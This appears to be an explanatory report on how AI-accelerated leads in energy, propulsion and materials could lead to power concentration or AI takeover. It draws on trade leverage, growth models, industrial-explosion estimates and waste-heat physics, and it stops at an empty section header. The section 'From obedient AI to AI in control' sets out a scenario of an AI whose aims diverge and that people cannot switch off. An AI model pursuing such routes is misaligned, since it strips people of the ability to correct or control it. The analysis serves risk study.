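# Control of Energy, Propulsion and Materials Technology as a Route to AI-Enabled Loss of Human Control

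## How control of a technology could become control of people

Control of energy, propulsion or materials technology is one proposed way that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give a few people, or an AI system, lasting power over humanity. AI would find a much better reactor, engine or material, the rest of the world would come to depend on it, and whoever controlled the supply would set the terms of access. The proposal combines two older ideas. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines, and so might leave human intelligence far behind. Scholars of trade have long held that a country can gain power over its neighbours by supplying something they cannot do without.

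Most other production, transport and weaponry depends on energy, propulsion and materials, which is why this report focuses on them. Factories, fertiliser plants and data centres need power; freight, missiles and satellites need engines; and the quality of chips, batteries, turbine blades and armour is limited by their materials. A lead in cheap power would therefore change the costs of every company and every army, unlike a lead in video compression, which might make one company rich.

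Power concentration and loss of human control are different outcomes. In power concentration, political, economic or military power shifts to so few actors that most people lose any real say. The AI obeys its operator (the person, company or state that directs it and benefits from its work), and the operator holds the power. In loss of human control, the AI system itself holds the power, and humanity can no longer direct or correct what it does. The philosopher MacAskill (2025) also lists human takeover and AI takeover as separate dangers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

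### The five steps

The route has five steps:

1. AI speeds up research and development.
2. One actor gains a lead in a technology that others need.
3. The lead outlasts other people's attempts to copy it.
4. The actor turns the lead into leverage or force.
5. Nobody can reverse the result.

Control of a technology leads to control of people by this route only if all five steps happen. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. If each had a 50% chance, the figure would be about 3%. These percentages are invented, and very fast AI progress would probably make several steps more likely at once. Still, being sure of one step gives little reason to be confident in the whole chain.

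**Faster research.** MacAskill estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human one, he expects a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. He expects fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, to speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Reactors, rocket engines and new alloys have to pass physical tests. If those tests limit the speed of progress, an AI company could be years ahead in software but have no lead in engines, and this route to control would fail at its first step.

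**A lead in something others need.** Faster research gives no project a lead if every project has it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale argues that whether one project pulls ahead depends on how suddenly AI improves. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, one project would be alone in having technologies otherwise decades away. If progress took months or years, as pimpale thinks the present kind of AI implies, several projects could advance together without a large gap between them. The technology must also matter to other people, since a superb engine for deep-space probes gives its owner no power over a country that launches none.

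**A lead that lasts.** Technology spreads through trade, copying, espionage and independent discovery, but some writers expect that once AI does AI research, the gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. That claim depends on arguments about growth. Even a lasting lead in AI may not secure a lead in reactors, because a rival with weaker AI can buy a reactor, take it apart and hire away the people who built it, and copying a working design is usually easier than finding one. An actor can avoid this by keeping the machine secret and selling only the electricity or launches it provides. Rivals who see the danger may also sabotage the project before it matures.

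**Leverage or force.** Leverage is the ability to make others comply because refusing would hurt them more than it would hurt whoever is threatening them. Force is harder to use against a victim that has nuclear weapons. According to pimpale, deterrence works if the victim's leaders are able and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons survive, and retaliation would hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. A new weapon has to remove at least one of these conditions. A company faces a further obstacle because the government of the country where its plants are located can seize them.

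Throughout history, great power has often ended when a ruler died or a rival caught up. Power would become irreversible only if these usual remedies failed. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe how that could happen. Rulers have so far needed generals, officials, soldiers and taxpaying workers, any of whom could withdraw their help, but AI might do all of their work. A self-reinforcing lead could eliminate outside rivals. Values built into AI systems could outlive the person who chose them, and a society might become unable to function without the technology. If any one of these mechanisms fails badly enough, people will still have a way to reverse the concentration of power.

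An actor could also gain great power without any of this technology, for instance through a coup carried out by AI-controlled forces, so a break in the chain from control of technology to control of people would block only one route.

### Where leverage comes from

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of leverage through trade. Its central idea, the "influence effect", is that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself, as the economist Barry Eichengreen explains. Both sides gain while the trade continues, but the dominant state has power over its partners because they would lose more if the trade stopped.

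Economic size is therefore a poor guide to a country's influence. Ernest Liu and David Yang have tested Hirschman's predictions against trade data in a working paper covered by Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

Hirschman's account works best for relations between two countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) extend the argument to networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. In 1977 about 500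 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others and harder to leave, so the banks came to depend on it.

A state with authority over such a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. More generally, a chokepoint is a good, facility or service that many need, few supply and nobody can replace quickly. Control of a technology can also make watching possible, since a company that sells the world its power or launches would probably see early who was building an alternative.

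A state that holds the hub of a network also needs laws and agencies that let it use that position. The United States and its allies could shut a country's banks out of SWIFT. On the internet, where much of the traffic also ran through American companies, the United States gathered information on a huge scale but had no institutions for cutting other states off. An AI company with the world's best reactors might similarly be able to observe its customers but unable to refuse them service against its own government's wishes.

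A good can be essential without giving any one supplier power over the people who need it. Everybody needs oil, for example, but Farrell and Newman judge the international market too diversified to offer a single point of control. The same would hold for electricity if many countries could generate it cheaply by different means. To gain this power, an operator needs to control the one reactor, fuel or alloy without which others cannot compete.

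Even a real chokepoint gives its holder only limited power over others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as a way to gain "a bargaining advantage over others in a contained system", which falls far short of ruling them. Using a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to look for alternatives. When the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chip makers. Farrell and Newman describe the networks that contain such chokepoints as lasting but not permanent, because states stay in them only until the disadvantages of staying outweigh those of leaving.

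### A worked example

Suppose that one country sells another a reactor fuel that nobody else can make. Stopping the sale would cost the buyer 5 units a year and the seller 1. A substitute will arrive in two years whatever happens, and the seller's profit on the trade will then end in any case. Leaving out interest, a cutoff that lasts until the substitute arrives would cost:

| Time from now | Wait for the substitute | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
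|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 years | 10 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 5 | 1 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | None | 0 | 0 |

The buyer always stands to lose five times as much as the seller, but both losses shrink steadily as the substitute gets closer. Today the buyer would accept any demand that makes it lose less than 10. A demand that makes it lose 6 would succeed now but fail after about ten months, when the buyer would lose less by waiting for the substitute. Once the substitute is available, the seller has no threat left to make.

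So the seller has a reason to hurry, and to ask for something it can keep. A military base or a change of constitution, once given, may outlast the dependence that produced it. The most valuable concession would be a promise to abandon the substitute. Suppose the seller demands that promise plus 3 units a year. The buyer gives up 6 units over two years, which is less than the 10 it would lose in a cutoff, but 30 over ten years. Any government that looks more than about three years and four months ahead does better to refuse and endure the cutoff.

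The threat is weaker if the buyer would never have developed the substitute without the cutoff, because the seller then gives up a trade that might have run for many years. Over ten years the seller would lose 10 units, exactly as much as the buyer, and the threat would no longer be credible. But counting losses in units understates the threat when a cutoff could cause a collapse. A country that cannot heat its homes or run its water pumps may not last the two years until a substitute is ready.

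### How much power would count as decisive

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage required changes over time, since a technology that could have been used to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also warns that domination may be much harder than destruction. Being able to destroy its rivals does not by itself let a state govern them, and the state may need to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

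Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. In pimpale's narrower definition, an actor must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. A plague that would kill 99% of humanity might count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. A treaty that put all advanced AI work under one international project, with strong punishments for defectors, could qualify without any use of force. This definition is more useful for energy, propulsion and materials because it depends on something fairly concrete, whether the leader can stop others from building a substitute. An operator who sells the world cheap fusion power but cannot prevent a rival reactor has leverage, perhaps a great deal, but not a decisive strategic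 advantage.

Recent writers define power concentration differently. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar defines it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. She points out that seizing one government would not be enough, because no institution today makes all those decisions. Stead and Hobbs require three things: AI lets a few actors acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes entrenched. Hadshar treats permanence as a probable consequence rather than part of the definition. A ten-year energy monopoly that left most of the world without a say could therefore meet her definition but not theirs.

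A decisive strategic advantage and a concentration of power can each occur without the other. A broad alliance of democracies might hold a decisive strategic advantage while its citizens kept the right to vote. Power could also concentrate without any decisive moment, as in a fictional scenario by Hadshar where company executives gain control through thousands of small recommendations from the AI systems that advise a government.

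### From obedient AI to AI in control

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find that people who fear domination by the first actor to build superintelligent AI largely agree with people who fear extinction about how fast and how far AI will advance. The two groups disagree about whether the operator can keep such a system under control. A third camp rejects their shared forecast and expects AI to take over many human tasks without producing weapons or technologies that overturn the existing order. If this camp is right, neither variant of the chain would get past its early steps.

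For those who accept the premise, an operator's success could make a later loss of control to AI more likely. Running thousands of reactors or a fleet of launch vehicles faster than rivals can respond would mean handing much of the work to AI. The operator may also want fewer people involved, because generals, engineers and board members can refuse orders. Replacing them reduces that risk, but it also removes people who might have noticed that the AI was no longer following instructions, or who knew how to run the plant without it. If the AI's aims then turned out to differ from the operator's, only a handful of people at the top of an automated organisation would be left to oppose it, and the populations that depended on the power stations it ran could not easily switch it off.

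An AI system with no such operator would start from a weaker position, because it would have to gain control of reactors, factories and launch sites that belong to others.

One reason power might stay spread out, according to Hadshar, is that people who seek it may hesitate to use an AI system that could turn on them. If only one developer remained, she thinks an AI takeover might become less likely, because a developer without competitors would feel less pressure to skimp on safety. But the struggle to become the only developer could raise the stakes and lead the contenders to take greater risks.

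## Growth models of how a temporary lead becomes permanent

A country or company that gets ahead in technology usually loses its lead as others copy it. But some growth models predict that once AI can do all human work, a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one, and a modest lead would widen until the leader produced almost everything. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought makes this case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, leaving aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. His argument concerns people who hold power through obedient AI. It would apply to an AI system only if that system controlled its own economy.

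### Why a lead could widen

In recent history most economies have grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two countries both grow at 2% a year and one starts twice as large, it stays twice as large and always has 67% of their combined output.

Under superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. Davidson expects this after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work. A country cannot use its output to manufacture more workers today, but with AGI it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would be used to build still more workers.

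He illustrates the idea with a simple equation. Let Y be a country's output and k a constant, and suppose that output grows in proportion to its own square:

dY/dt = kY²

The percentage growth rate is then kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Dividing both sides by Y² and integrating from time 0, when output is Y₀, gives

1/Y₀ − 1/Y(t) = kt

which rearranges to

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

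Take k = 0.01 and two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, do not trade and do not share technology:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 3.3% | 1.25% | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 10% | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0% | 98% |

The leader's output becomes infinite at time 50, which is impossible in a real economy. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* lists this among the common objections to such models. But the leader can pull far ahead long before then. Both countries follow the same curve, with the follower always 50 units of time behind, so the leader's relative advantage increases as growth speeds up. In a more realistic example from Davidson, the leader's output is 50% larger and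 growth is 3% a year, which puts the leader 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, that 14-year lead contains seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

Growth can also become explosive with weaker feedback than in his equation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that accumulates data and automates more tasks. In the model, productivity rises with output raised to a power ω, and any ω above zero produces explosive growth, even though each additional piece of data adds less than the last.

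### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as self-contained. Davidson argues that once countries trade, the trading bloc is the unit that grows. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the others would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country that wants to outgrow the world therefore has to exceed half of world output first. A country with 25% could not easily reach that share by bargaining, because its share would shrink without a deal.

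Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States past half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If US output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70% of the total. The comparison is weak, since Britain took four centuries to go from 1% to 8% and ended far short of a majority. An alliance could reach a majority more easily, since by his figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

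Output in the equation is also a single number, whereas a real economy needs particular goods, and no country makes all of them. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch lithography-machine maker ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third everywhere. A leader that had more than half of world output before would still have more than half. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that kept it ahead.

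This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40. If the leader's output falls by two-thirds and everyone else's by half, both sides produce 20 and the leader loses its majority. Hirschman's question about who would lose more if trade stopped applies here too. A supplier like ASML could also demand a large share of the gains in return for its help, especially if a rival with slightly worse AI would soon make its own offers.

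### Copying

Davidson is least sure about technology diffusion. In the twentieth century Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that already existed. AI companies have caught up with one another in a similar way. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of performance against computing time, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model that is for sale. It also seems unrealistic to Davidson that a government could keep every copy of a robot or chip away from people who want to take one apart.

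A company that sells a robot abroad receives the price but does not bear the loss to its country when foreign engineers learn from the robot. Companies would therefore keep selling unless their government banned these profitable sales. A ban would make the country poorer in the short run in order to raise its share of future output. Many citizens of a democracy would dislike such a policy, particularly if it shut out other democracies.

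Much of the new machinery might come from foreign factories. AI's thinking is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to instruct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. A single AI company might charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profit, but if several companies competed, the German firms might keep most of it.

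He therefore expects a lead to survive only if somebody makes a large, well-coordinated effort to protect it. This could be a small group that has staged a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy, since it could block any trade it wanted. But power would then have become concentrated before the country outgrew any others. It could also be a US-led alliance that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips, or a Chinese-led bloc that tries the same against its rivals.

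A serious reply to this argument is that rivals would copy at human speed, while the leader's research would move much faster. Suppose that AI makes the leader's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, while engineers elsewhere still need two years to buy a new machine, figure out how it works and build their own. By then the leader would have made 200 years' worth of progress, and the copy would be obsolete. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because AI systems would do the research and no employee would know enough to be worth bribing. MacAskill compares a tenfold acceleration, for people and institutions that do not speed up with technology, to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

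The strength of this argument depends on what AI the followers have. Their systems could study a machine too, and a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. If AI also made the followers 100 times faster, two years of copying would shrink to about a week, and they would still be behind by two years of progress at the normal pace. If it made them only 20 times faster, copying would take about five weeks, during which the leader would make ten years' worth of progress. So a lead of a few months could matter enormously while AI was improving very fast, but much less once that improvement slowed and the followers had systems nearly as good.

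The reply is also weaker for reactors, engines and alloys, because having to build and test them would slow the leader as well as the copier.

### The precedent problem

Davidson considers another objection, that outgrowing everyone else would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

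People might join anyway, just as they join coups despite the risk that someone will later oust them. A common ideology such as democracy could unite a bloc, and no faction inside it could unite in the same way. AI might also help members make binding promises never to split. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the points about ideology and government the most compelling. The point about government holds only while the government remains stronger than the companies that produce its growth.

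Overall, he thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it worked hard enough to prevent diffusion, but that nobody knows whether it would. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a summary of a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, suggests that an economy twice the size of a rival's could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Such dominance is doubtful against a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is already many times larger than Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia.

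### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by automating its research before anyone else, then protect its lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's thinking, adjusted for quality, but few of the factories and machines.

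It would have to acquire those before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, which is four times annual world output. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months. If this capital can build a copy of itself every month, it doubles nine times:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

That exceeds the $400 trillion in everyone else's hands, provided that theirs does not grow in the meantime.

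The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. If it is three months, the company would have $8 trillion at the end, or 2% of the total. If it is a year, Davidson's estimate for the period right after AGI, the company would have $1.7 trillion. For this reason, he said he would bet against it.

He later added a note that makes the company's chances look better. He now thinks the right starting point is the AI that exists just after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without waiting for more or better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, before it reached its limits, this process could have the same effect as multiplying the available computing power about ten trillion times. AI of that quality might find ways to make physical capital copy itself much faster than once a year.

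A company would also leak less technology than a country, because it can refuse sales that would help its rivals. But its government would see that the company was gaining industrial strength it could turn into military power, and would have strong reason to intervene.

### How fast robots could build robots

Monthly doubling would require an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how it might unfold in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025):

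| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | A one-time gain of about 10 times |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

The figure for the first stage comes from multiplying three rough estimates. Real-time advice might double each worker's output, better planning might triple firms' output, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong doubted the last estimate, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Without it, the gain would be about sixfold.

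*The Industrial Explosion* makes two estimates for the second stage. The first is based on American manufacturing, which produces about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital. At that rate, the capital could in principle reproduce itself in about two years, or perhaps one if AI managed it better. The second is based on a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker, it would earn back its cost in about five months. Building new factories would lengthen this to between one and two years, though savings on engineers and managers might bring it back to about one. Both estimates are rough, and the paper gives "on the order of a year" in its main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

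The last stage involves atomically precise manufacturing, the proposed ability to build products by placing molecules in exact positions. The estimated doubling times for this stage are based on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but neither animal can build a power station, and nobody has designed a machine that could both build one and reproduce at that rate. Some of the LessWrong readers thought days or weeks was too slow for a superintelligent AI. Another pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't make new panels until its existing ones have collected enough energy, which limits how fast it can grow with present solar technology.

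These stages are relevant to Davidson's growth argument through the rate of learning, which is how quickly an industry's costs fall as it produces more. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data for robots, so they use data from other industries to guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. One doubling corresponds to the equation with Y², while five would mean a much weaker feedback.

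The next table applies this range to the two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1. Each learns only from its own production.

| Doublings of output before the growth rate doubles | Leader's share once it has grown 20 times | Leader's share once it has grown 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 83% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 91% |
| Growth rate never rises | 67% | 67% |

The leader gets close to total dominance only if learning is quick or growth continues for a very long time. If the follower can learn from both the leader's factories and its own, the gap widens less, or not at all.

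According to Davidson and Hadshar, a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to an AI takeover involve new factories and machines under the AI's control.

### An estimate from industrial data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI and robots can replace every worker and that no other technology improves.

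*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* contains the mathematics. Let x be the list of every industry's output. Production uses up inputs Ax and wears out equipment Dx, and it requires a stock of buildings and machines Kx. If everything left over goes into new capacity, and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x − Ax − Dx = gKx

Solving this gives the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. After allowing for the cost of robots and computing, harder mining and construction delays, the calculated doubling time is between nine months and 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If people consume a realistic share of the output, doubling takes between 1.2 and 2.2 years. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

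This growth is so much faster than today's because extra machines currently have no one to operate them. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces what has worn out. An economy that manufactured its own workers could put most of its output into growth. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock at a job that pays people $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

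The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy is the slowest to expand of the sectors that matter for growth, and it cannot double within two years of full automation even if nobody's consumption rises. Anyone with a power source that was much quicker to build could therefore get through the slowest part of the transition first.

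Readers have asked whether shortages would stop this growth. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little harm. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* expect advanced chips to be the bottleneck. Binder doubts this because chips are a small part of the capital that a growing economy needs, but he says he has not examined the question in detail.

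Growth in Binder's model is fast but exponential. Its rate stays constant because he holds technology fixed, so two automated economies that reinvest equally would keep the same relative size. A lead requires starting earlier or reinvesting more. A two-year head start means four times the production. If two equal countries can both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A government that can hold down its people's consumption might therefore overtake a rival with better AI. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one.

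In this model, a head start gives the leader a fixed ratio over its rivals, and only while both keep growing. However, Binder expects AI to transform technology within a few doublings, which would reintroduce Davidson's feedback. His calculation also leaves open whether AI will be able to replace every worker. An EA Forum note introducing Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the criticism that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

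### Why most economists expect slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that it will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will get no better than it was in 2023. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology.

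An economic argument supports the prediction, however. When production needs many different tasks, the ones that cannot speed up come to limit total output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes this precise for physical work. A task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the task does, or unless each extra unit of the task becomes worth more and more without limit. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated, unlimited computing power will not remove the need for human labour.

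Binder answers that such a task would limit growth only late. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If AI had not done so, the leader's advantage would stop widening. If output doubled three times before each doubling of the growth rate, the leader in the earlier example would have 83% of the two countries' output at that point.

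New technologies may also take time to raise measured productivity. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports an argument by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that firms must first make large investments in reorganisation, which official statistics largely miss. That would delay an explosion without preventing it. The delay might still matter, since it would give followers time to obtain good AI before the leader's factories had doubled many times.

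History does little to settle whether growth will accelerate again. The economist Michael Kremer's model supports the idea that growth accelerated over thousands of years as the economy became larger, but *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that the model may no longer predict this when more recent data are included. The paper adds that nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times. Coefficient Giving, however, points out that growth today is far faster than it was in the distant past, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase. Growth models also give different predictions because they use different assumptions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* reviews several of them and calls their predictions "radically assumption-sensitive".

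### Claiming what nobody owns

Even a leader that had outgrown everyone would not automatically stay ahead. Its growth would eventually stop as its technology approached physical limits, while the others kept growing until they caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by seizing resources that nobody yet owns, such as the high seas, patents and, above all, the sun's energy, nearly all of which misses the Earth.

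Suppose the Earth has 100 units of resources and the leader owns 25. Because its technology is better, it currently produces 90% of world output. If nothing else happens, the others will learn to use their 75 units equally well, and the leader's share of output will fall to 25%. Now suppose that 900 more units become available in space while the leader is still ahead, and that countries claim them in proportion to their output. The leader claims 810. It then owns 835 of the 1,000 units, so it keeps most of the resources even after everyone has the same technology.

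In this example the leader has 90% of output before the claims and ends with about 84% of resources, so its lead becomes permanent but does not grow. To enlarge its lead, the leader would have to claim a larger share of resources than its share of output. That could happen if there is a first-mover advantage, a gain from acting first that later entrants cannot win back by equal effort. For instance, the first country with cheap launches might occupy the best positions and then refuse to leave. Davidson thinks such winner-takes-all dynamics are plausible but does not try to settle whether they exist.

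Other countries would probably see the danger while they still had some power to resist, and a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources. It could try to reassure the others by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty. They would then have to decide whether to rely on a promise they would soon be too weak to enforce.

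## Physical analysis of energy, propulsion and materials as sources of power

A growth model that represents output as a single number doesn't show which machines a leader would need. Physics narrows the possibilities because some limits apply to every engineer, human or artificial. For example, better AI might find a much cheaper reactor design, but the reactor would still have to release its waste heat.

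### Energy and the heat it leaves behind

The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks an area of πR². Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Even this tiny share comes to about 174,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Earth reflects roughly 30% of it and absorbs the remaining 122,000 terawatts. The astrobiologists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a figure for humanity's energy consumption that works out at about 20 terawatts, or one six-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

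Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could provide more energy than sunlight does. Seawater contains enough deuterium, one fusion fuel, to last for a very long time. The obstacle is heat, because almost all the energy people use, whether in a motor, a furnace or a computer chip, ends up warming the surroundings. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Absorbed sunlight averages about 238 watts per square metre over the whole globe. Without a greenhouse effect, Earth would settle at the temperature where it radiated the same amount:

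σT⁴ = 238, so T ≈ 255 K

Now suppose that fusion plants released heat equal to half the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth would have to radiate 1.5 times as much, and its temperature would rise by the fourth root of that:

T = 255 × 1.5^(1/4) ≈ 282 K

This is a warming of about 27 K. Greenhouse gases keep the real surface at an average of about 288 K. Balbi and Lingam's model includes the atmosphere and gives the same percentage rise, which from 288 K means a warming of 31 K. The next table applies their formula to smaller amounts of heat, and shows how soon energy use would reach each level if it grew at a constant rate:

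| Energy use compared with today | Heat (watts per square metre) | Warming of the surface | Time to reach it if use doubles every year | Time to reach it at 2% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1 K | 3 years | 116 years |
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2 K | 7 years | 233 years |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11 K | 10 years | 349 years |
| 3,000 times | 120 | 31 K | 12 years | 404 years |

These figures may be a little low. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on the heat that one study projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100. It gave 0.36 K of warming, whereas detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts the ultimate limit at a surface temperature of 373 K, the boiling point of water, though farming and most cities would fail long before then. Reaching 373 K would take about 11,000 times today's energy use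 by Balbi and Lingam's formula, which is less than two doublings beyond the last row of the table.

The dates in the table are not forecasts of economic growth, because an economy can grow without using more energy, as those of several rich countries have in recent decades. But an industrial explosion would consist of more factories and robots, which would probably need much more energy even if each one became more efficient.

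Solar panels on the ground add less heat per unit of electricity than fusion plants, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel adds 20 units of heat for every 100 units of sunlight that reach it. If the panel also turns 20% of that sunlight into electricity, it adds one unit of heat per unit of electricity. A fusion plant that converts 40% of its heat into electricity adds 2.5. Panels on dark ground would add even less heat, but solar power on Earth is limited by the sunlight that arrives.

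An actor who wanted thousands of times the energy used today would therefore have a strong reason to use it in space. Power beamed down to Earth would end up as heat there, just as fusion power would. Panels orbiting the Sun that caught a thousandth of its light would collect about two million times as much as falls on Earth. Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, thinks a leader could claim this resource to make a temporary lead permanent. Owning it would give the leader little leverage over people on Earth, because they would never have depended on it. But it would provide the industrial strength to build things that others could not match, including weapons.

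### Why cheap fusion is weak leverage

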